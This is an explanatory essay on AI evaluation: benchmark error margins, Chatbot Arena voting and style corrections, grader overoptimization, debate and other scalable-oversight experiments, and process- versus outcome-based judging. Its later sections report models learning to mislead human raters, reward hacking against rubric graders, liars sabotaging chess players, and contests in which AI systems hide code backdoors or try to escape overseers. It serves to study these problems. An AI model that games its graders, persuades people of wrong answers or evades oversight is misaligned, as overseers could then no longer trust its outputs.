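Stockfish's developers often run more than 100,000 games to test one patch. Once they have a large opening book, each additional game takes only computing time. Benchmarks for other AI systems are far smaller, partly because people have to prepare them. To choose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is

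1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 300 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/300), or 5.7 percentage points either way. The margins for some other sizes, also at a 50% pass rate, are as follows:

| Number of tasks | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 (main set of FrontierCode 1.1) | ±9.8 |
| 300 | ±5.7 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±4.4 |
| 731 (public SWE-Bench Pro) | ±3.6 |
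| 960,400 | ±0.1 |

The last row has roughly the precision of the 184,664-game Stockfish test that Pollock posted. The chess test reached that precision with only about a fifth as many trials because so many of its games were draws or cancelled out in pairs. It measured a gain of 0.16 percentage points, which would be less than half a task on a benchmark of 300 tasks.

Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces the noise, much as playing both colours of an opening does. Suppose each model passes about half of 300 tasks. If they attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be 8 percentage points. Suppose instead that they attempt the same tasks, and the new model solves 30 that the old one fails but fails 15 that the old one solves. The new model then leads by 15 tasks, or 5 points. Only the 45 tasks on which they differ add noise, and chance typically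 moves the lead by about √45, or 6.7 tasks. The margin of error is about 4.4 points, so the lead is just large enough to be convincing.

Running the same tasks again reduces uncertainty less than playing more games does. It averages out the luck in a model's attempts, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. If a model always solves half of the 300 tasks and never solves the others, every run gives 50%, but its pass rate on similar tasks outside the benchmark is still uncertain by 5.7 points.

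A few hundred tasks are enough to detect large gains. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% is more than ten times its margin of error, even without counting the added precision of comparing scores on the same tasks. The benchmark's broken tasks are a much larger source of error than its sample size, and adding thousands more tasks with the same faults would not reduce that error.

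## Replacing a result with votes or grader scores

Most requests to a chatbot have no proof to check and no test to run. If someone asks for a wedding speech, no rule settles which of two speeches is better, but developers can ask people which one they prefer and treat each choice like the result of a game.

### How an arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at Berkeley and is now called Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describes how the site worked in its first months. A visitor typed a request and got two answers side by side from models whose names were hidden. The visitor picked one answer, called it a tie or voted that both were bad, and only then saw the names. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

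The operators calculate ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a positive number π for its strength. The probability that voters prefer A to B is

P = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Writing π as 10^(R/400), where R is a rating, turns this into the Elo formula from chess. A computer then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, much as engine testers calculate all the ratings in a pool at once.

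In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the main ranking with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 7-point lead means that voters should prefer Carbon to Argon about 51% of the time, which is close to the smallest difference the votes can detect. IT之家 reported that in September the top two models had margins of error of 5 points (27,189 votes) and 4 points (72,099 votes). *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also warns that these ratings can give the wrong odds between related versions of a model.

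### Precision and correctness

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 factual questions, and one voter per question compares their answers. On 80 questions the answers are equally accurate, but B writes more attractively and gets 48 of the votes. On 12 questions only A is right, and voters choose A on 8 of them. On the other 8 only B is right, and voters choose B on 7. In total, A gets 32 + 8 + 1 = 41 votes.

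A judge who knew the right answers, and split the vote evenly when both models were equally accurate, would give A 40 + 12 = 52% of the vote. That share would put A 14 Elo points ahead, but the voters put it 63 points behind. Collecting more votes of this kind reduces the margin of error on A's share from 3 percentage points with 1,000 votes to 0.1 with a million, but the measured share only gets closer to 41%, which is 11 points too low.

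Real voters seem to reward things that only look like accuracy. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and estimated how strongly each of various features of an answer was associated with winning. For a sample of conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for citations to irrelevant pages, so voters apparently rewarded the two almost equally. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

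In July 2026 Arena published a much larger check, covering more than two million claims from real conversations. Search programs looked for evidence on each claim and estimated the probability that it was true. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims held up. Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than the others, and Arena called preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal". When it gave accuracy more weight, OpenAI's models rose or stayed level, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. The search programs can make mistakes, so the check compares votes with another estimate of the truth.

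Arena now offers an optional ranking in which accuracy counts for 25%. A model whose answer contains no checkable claims ties on accuracy if the other model's claims are true, and wins on accuracy if they are false.

### Correcting for style and length

The operators had already tried to remove the influence of style from the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the correction they introduced in August 2024. For each pair of answers, they calculate

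length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The length difference, measured as the gap in words divided by the combined word count, is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 words, although both pairs differ by 20 words. The calculation then estimates a rating for each model together with a value for length. Suppose a length difference of 1 is worth 120 Elo points. If model A typically writes twice as much as model B, the length difference is 1/3 and length accounts for 40 points of A's lead, so an uncorrected lead of 50 points shrinks to 10.

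Li and colleagues corrected for headings, bold text and lists as well as length, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Tone also affects votes. In a later analysis by Arena, very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a gap of 100 Elo points. When the operators also corrected for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose. According to a statement by the operators that Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 to appeal to voters and had not made this clear enough.

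A correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A long answer may win because it explains each step, and the correction can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the extra words. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials as a remedy.

The method also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. In May 2026 the operators began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat. They found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a correction for each bias.

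### Private tests and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Companies could gain an advantage from how they enter a chatbot ranking even if everyone agreed to rank by preference alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that some companies had been testing many unreleased variants on the ranking site under false names, and could publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

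Chance alone makes the best of several scores too high. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with models from four other companies or laboratories between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average, and one that publishes the highest of 27 gains about 21.

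Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in strength. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and the gain faded as new votes came in.

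The operators' figure looks about right for identical variants. With 3,000 votes and no ties, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings is on average 14 points too high. Ties reduce the noise and bring the 14 points closer to 11.

Variants that really differ are a harder case. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had done about equally well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. The operators argue in *Feedback on Figure 7* that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job. Stockfish's developers also test thousands of patches and keep the best, which is safe because they want the engine that wins the most games, and their tests measure that. The variant that wins the most votes, however, may be the most charming of the 27 rather than the most accurate.

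The second complaint was about data. The team estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely available weights together had received 29.7%. To test how useful this data is, the researchers trained a small model three times, changing only the share of its training data that came from arena conversations. As this share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

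The operators objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, since GPT-4o judged this experiment. But recent conversations could still help a company prepare, since 7.3% of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This deals with lucky scores much as a fresh regression test does for Stockfish. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows every company to test several variants and commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had quietly stopped using, compared with 47 it had officially retired. Their main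 demand was that Arena publish every private score permanently, but under the 2026 policy companies still receive those scores in private, along with conversation data.

### Training against a grader

Votes take days to collect, and training a model requires far more judgements than people can supply. So developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. A grader is anything that assigns a score used in place of a result, and a reward model is one kind of grader.

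Reward models can predict votes very well. In July 2026 Arena began using one to rate new models within hours. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at more than 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it identified the higher-rated one over 90% of the time. But the developers of those models had presumably not trained them to score well with this grader.

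Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when developers optimise against a grader. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges, and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They could then raise a small grader's score and measure how the gold score changed.

A simple way to raise the score is to have a model write n answers and keep the one the grader rates highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score of the chosen answer follows

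gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved away from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants. For this method, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when d = 3, or about 22,000 answers. The small grader's own score follows a similar curve with a much lower β. If that β is 0.05, the score rises from 1.8 at d = 2 to 2.55 at d = 3.

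The highest-scoring of a few answers is usually good, but as the number of answers grows into the thousands, the top one is increasingly likely to be one that the grader has badly overrated. Training a model to get high scores from the grader produced the same pattern, with the gold score first rising and then falling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later researchers also found this pattern in training methods without a separate reward model.

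The gold model was itself only a model, so this experiment couldn't show how people would react. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested that directly. After training on a reward based on human approval, a model persuaded people to accept more of its wrong answers. A second model, rewarded only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test, became more accurate, and people's mistaken approvals rose much less. The second model's explanations on the question-answering task were so unconvincing that people often said they were unsure, so the approval-based reward had evidently taught the first model to persuade.

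### Graders with a list of criteria

Many developers now give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include saying when to call an ambulance and asking about other symptoms. The grader, a language model, checks the answer against each criterion, and the developer trains on the total score.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into parts:

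score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise averages out over many answers, as it does over many votes, but the bias remains, and training can increase it. If a closing paragraph that declares the answer complete raises the score by half a point without improving the answer, training will reinforce that paragraph as readily as a real improvement worth half a point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one such case, in which models fooled the grader by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

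A second, stronger grader that plays no part in the training can detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used one to test models trained on medical and scientific rubrics, and found that the models learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. To make the score harder to exploit, it randomly left out some of the criteria at each training step. This raised the stronger grader's scores by up to 3% on one set of medical questions and 7% on a set of research questions. The gains are modest, and the stronger grader may share some of the weaker one's biases.

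*RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts. Arena repaired a faulty criterion of its own in September 2026. One of its measures for AI agents gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. The operators changed the measure to judge every turn of the conversation.

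Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't remove the influence of style either. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 study, found that the preferences of language model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

### When preference is the result

For some tasks, a vote measures success as well as a win does in chess. If someone asks for a joke or a picture for a birthday card, the developer wants that person to like it, and the vote records whether they did. An expert would be a worse judge, because only the person who wrote the request knows what they had in mind. In *Search Arena*, three experts reviewed 100 of the votes and agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreements must have been matters of taste rather than mistakes.

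The operators wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing on the site helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". They also have a good argument against ranking by accuracy alone. In Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, they compare a long, helpful answer that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true, and say that people would choose the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. A model could also get a perfect accuracy score by never claiming anything.

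This argument is weaker when voters can't tell whether an answer is right. A person who prefers a confident answer about tenancy law would probably change their vote if they learned that the answer was wrong. Their vote was a mistaken estimate of which answer would serve them better. In Arena's check of two million claims, answers about law and government were the least accurate of any field.

The purpose of the votes also determines how to read a change in them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose even among votes from the same person. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level in 2024, so people had become harder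 to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

A developer who wants to know whether a model has deteriorated should subtract this drift. Chen and colleagues measured the drift on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to please users, because those users really were less satisfied.

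## Helping a weaker judge decide

Voters can't reward the right answer if they can't tell which answer is right. Some researchers therefore try to help the judge, for example by having a second AI system point out mistakes in the first one's answer. Methods that let a less able judge supervise a more able system are called scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that if the judge's verdicts are accurate, developers can use them as feedback to improve the stronger system.

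To score a method for helping a weaker judge, experimenters need questions whose answers they know. They hide the answers from the judge and count how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 75% with the method, and 90% with all the information the experimenters have. The method has then closed half of the 30-point gap. This is outcome-based evaluation applied to judging, with correct verdicts counted instead of chess wins.

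The judge also has to be weaker than the system in some real way. Some experimenters use a smaller model as the judge, and others give the advisers a text that the judge can't read. The results may not carry over to a judge who is weaker in a different way.

### Honest and dishonest chess advisers

Chess is a convenient place to test advice from a stronger system. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed training two kinds of advisers, called oracles. One kind would try to make the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which one was giving the advice.

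A player who can't judge advice at all may still do better by following it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the oracle has a 20% chance of being honest. A player who obeys the oracle wins 20% of the time, and one who guesses wins 10%. To avoid such cases, Miller and colleagues wanted dishonest oracles to be common enough that always ignoring the advice would beat always obeying it. The player would then have to pick out the good advice to gain anything from the oracle.

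To measure the oracle's influence, the player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one. The main result would be the probability of honesty at which players stop ignoring the oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than 20% for anyone hoping to use a powerful AI system as an adviser.

Miller and colleagues expected the honest oracle's job to be hard too. The best move often looks strange to a person, and a dishonest oracle can copy anything an honest one says to defend itself.

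*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reported the first of two games that tried a similar idea with human advisers. Alex, whose rating Zane estimated very roughly at 800 to 900 on the US scale, played the engine Komodo 12 at a setting Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers rated up to about 1600 discussed each move with him in a group chat. Zane was honest, and the other two, Aphyer and Adam, tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest, but not which advisers were giving it.

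Alex won. With a rating gap of about 400 points, he would have scored only about 9% on his own, so the advice probably helped. But the ratings are rough guesses, and the engine gave away material for no reason.

After the game, Alex was still unsure whom to trust, and put a 70% chance on Aphyer being the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

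The liars also made mistakes. At move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was best, and tried to put Alex off by inventing a risk that the queen might be trapped. Alex played something safer. An engine later showed that the risk was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious blunder. Later Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but Alex refused because it looked suspicious.

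In the second game, the player was a beginner and the three advisers had ratings of about 1900 on the website Chess.com. Two of them were again lying. Short of time, the beginner followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, which let the engine take his queen. The honest adviser had insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The beginner lost, but afterwards he correctly named one liar, and then the other once he learned that there were two. Alex had won the first game despite misidentifying the liars.

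Two games are too few to establish a success rate, and Zane never organised a third. The participants in *Deception Chess* doubted that the first result would apply to much stronger advisers. Aphyer had spent most of the first game giving good advice to build trust, and thought 15 more moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex. In the second game, the player could not follow lines more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

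Others objected that the player should have been allowed to have the advisers play the position out against each other and copy the winner, since a liar can win such games only by playing good moves. Zane ruled this out because nobody could test a plan for controlling a powerful AI system many times before using it. The rule makes the game more like the problem of controlling AI, but it removes the method that engine developers depend on.

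### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. They hoped that a false answer would be hard to defend against an opponent that could expose each weak point.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers, one each, before a judge who had not read it. The debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per copy in each round. The copies could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge could trust those quotations.

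The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the model judge gained almost nothing from a consultant. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between the model judge's score without help and its score with the story. For people, debate closed between 70% and 97% of the gap, depending on how close to 100% they would have scored with the story. The 97% assumes a score of 89%, which comes from readers in an earlier study. People might have scored higher on these questions, because Khan and colleagues kept only those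 that careful readers all answered correctly.

The human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and they were right on 94% of those. They were right on about 77% of the rest, which a developer could treat as unresolved.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. Each model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the most convincing. This made the judge less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debates, because there it helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. Choosing the best of many answers had also misled the graders described earlier, but in that case no opponent argued against the answers.

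The marked quotations probably made the task much easier. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges were also weaker only in having less information, and would have had little need for a debate if they had been able to read the story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges, most of them less skilled than the debaters. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science.

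Debate beat consultancy across these tasks, but the results were mixed in the more important comparison, with a judge who answers the question alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped all but the weakest judge. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave the middling judges a small advantage or none, and the weakest judge did better alone.

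This is partly because judges can't benefit from objections they can't follow. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in the other side's argument.

The consultant in these experiments was an unusually bad adviser because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let it argue for the answer it would have chosen, which was correct on 84% of the questions where both sides had the same information. The judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debates, they noticed more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

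A judge can accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, and end up with about the same overall score. Suppose one judge always believes a consultant who is right 84% of the time. A second judge hears the same answers debated, accepts 90% of the correct ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. The second judge is right 83.6% of the time, almost as often as the first. But training the system on the first judge's verdicts would reward all of its mistakes, while training it on the second judge's would penalise half of them. Neither Khan nor Kenton trained models on the judges' verdicts, so these experiments don't show what such training would do.

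People who use a chatbot normally hear from one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the same structure as consultancy, and that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judge's errors happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) measured whether a single language model persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, but false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

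That protection covers few cases. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so they were both confident and right about 12% of the time. In one of the experiments, arguing for the truth also gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. The study suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive, which fits Khan's result that better consultants made judges less accurate.

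### Training a strong model on weak labels

A developer could also accept the judge's mistakes and hope that the stronger system doesn't learn them. A capable model may already be able to do a task, so even faulty examples may be enough to show it which task the developer wants done.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models of very different sizes. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They then calculated

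performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If these are 38%, 30% and 50%, the large model has recovered 8 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 40%. If it copied the small model exactly, it would recover 0%.

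One of the tasks was to find the best first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The large models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but in some cases recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size.

For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Suppose a larger model also reaches 38% in the example above but has a ceiling of 80%. It has recovered only 8 of the 50 points between the supervisor's 30% and its own ceiling, or 16%.

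Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by using two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. Each model labelled puzzles for the next larger one. This method, called bootstrapping, helped most with the largest student models.

Results on other tasks varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered only about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where those contradicted the supervisor's labels. Students trained as reward models, which predict the answer people would prefer, usually recovered only about 10%, and bootstrapping didn't help.

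Stockfish's developers can play matches to catch harmful mistakes that its network has copied from Leela. Burns and colleagues could check their students because they had the puzzle solutions. On some tasks, the students got better at first and then worse as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have improved the results, but a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when that was.

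The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. The large models had learned from text written by people, which probably included many examples of people doing these tasks well. Knowledge that no person has would not appear in such text, and it may be harder to get a model to use it. A future model might also imitate people's mistakes more easily than these models imitated a smaller model's.

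Weak checkers can still be useful if they are specialised. According to *Confirmation bias*, many researchers have improved a strong language model in some respect with feedback from a small model trained to check its work.

### Chains of overseers

Bootstrapping could in principle continue past human ability, with each trusted system overseeing a slightly stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play games in which one model oversaw another that tried to deceive it, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. They plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena.

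They expected each curve to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game, so its rating in the game is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until extra ability no longer helps, and then it is flat again. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed this pattern.

The slopes of the two lines determine who benefits as models improve. In debates, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In a contest about hiding faults in computer programs, the attackers' ratings rose faster than the reviewers', mainly because weaker attackers often failed to write a hidden fault that worked. Among faults that worked, those written by stronger models were no harder to spot.

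To see how a chain can help, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some contest against a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in either role. If the system to be controlled is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, the overseer is 400 points behind in a direct contest and succeeds 9% of the time.

With one system halfway between them, the chain has two steps. In each, the stronger side is 400 points ahead in general ability, which cancels the overseer's advantage. Each step therefore succeeds half the time, and the whole chain succeeds 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. Beyond that, adding steps lowers the chain's success rate because every step has to succeed, and with ten steps it falls to 23%.

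Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four contests, choosing the best number of steps for each. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general rating, they estimated these success rates:

| Contest | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
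| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would score 50%.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The calculation extends the fitted lines as if they never leveled off, although Engels and colleagues expect that they eventually will. It also multiplies the success rates of the steps, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If one kind of deception worked at every level, a chain that failed at one step would probably fail at the others too. Finally, the calculation assumes that each system that passes can be trusted to oversee the next.

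The measurements also have problems. Arena ratings measure general ability imperfectly because they partly reflect style. The models were deceptive only because the researchers had told them to be. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI system had escaped, so the result was that model's opinion, whereas the experimenters could check the answers in the other three contests.

The method may be more useful than the percentages. A developer could measure the two slopes for a real oversight task and see whether the overseer or the system gains more as both improve.

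### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The methods described so far don't add to the judge's own knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do that by finding ideas in AlphaZero that people don't use and teaching them to top players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, gave some reason to think that people could understand what AlphaZero had learned. It found many familiar chess concepts in the program's network, although the program was trained without any human games.

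AlphaZero's network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one of them with 16,384 entries. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights to multiply the numbers in a list by, so that the sum would be higher for the line of play AlphaZero chose than for the lines it considered and rejected. For example, if the weights are 0, 2 and 0, and the second number is 0.5 after the chosen move and 0.3 after a rejected one, the sums are 1.0 and 0.6, so the weights measure something the chosen line has more of. The chosen line had to have the higher sum at every move. Among the sets of weights that met this condition, the method chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. Each set found this way is a candidate concept.

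Most candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed each candidate concept, then checked whether the weaker version found AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games could, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

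Four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles then took part in the experiment. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
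| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to come out better after giving up the queen a few moves later, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

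Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25% to 47%. The margin of error on this 22-point gain is about 18 points if each puzzle counts as an independent trial. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If the lessons had done nothing and improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time.

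Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error would make the result much more certain, but it seems too small. With eight improvements and two declines adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the results vary enough between concepts that the standard error must be at least about 0.3.

The gain may also have other causes. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it could have been easier for some players. The lesson may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, rather than to use the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

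The answer key was AlphaZero's own moves, and AlphaZero can be wrong, as it was about many fortresses. If one of its concepts were mistaken, a grandmaster who learned it would still have scored higher on this test.

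## Judging the reasoning instead of the result

In the experiment with AlphaZero's concepts, a grandmaster earned a point for finding the program's move, whatever the reason. Process-based evaluation instead judges a system by whether each step of its work is sound, without relying on the final result. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer, 1/4, is correct, but the same method turns 46/68 into 4/8, which is wrong. A teacher who reads the working will see the mistake in the first question, but one who marks only answers will miss it until a question like the second comes up.

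Developers who can't judge an AI system's work as a whole have to decide how much to trust its results and how much to trust the steps behind them. The arguments for each depend on assumptions that hold only for some kinds of work.

### The case for results

The argument for judging a system by its results starts from the premise that the system can keep improving even when nobody can explain why its steps are good. Chess engines have improved this way for about twenty years.

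A second premise is that demanding an explanation would have blocked much of this progress. By 2023 Stockfish's expert-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than its neural network. Developers who accepted only an evaluation people could read would have given up many of those points, though perhaps not all, since Stockfish's developers had presumably put most of their effort into the network by then.

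In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. They understood only after the game that the move, now known as Move 37, was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human overseer could not have predicted how good the move was, so an overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it.

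Even supporters of process-based evaluation concede part of this argument. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out their case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They accept that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any one measure of performance. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way had replaced ones that people built from separate, understandable parts.

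The argument also needs a third premise, that the measured result is what the developers want. This is nearly true of winning at chess or Go. Farquhar and colleagues argue that in other tasks, a strategy nobody understands may be a discovery like Move 37, or it may score well only because the scoring is wrong in an unfamiliar situation. People can't reliably tell which it is.

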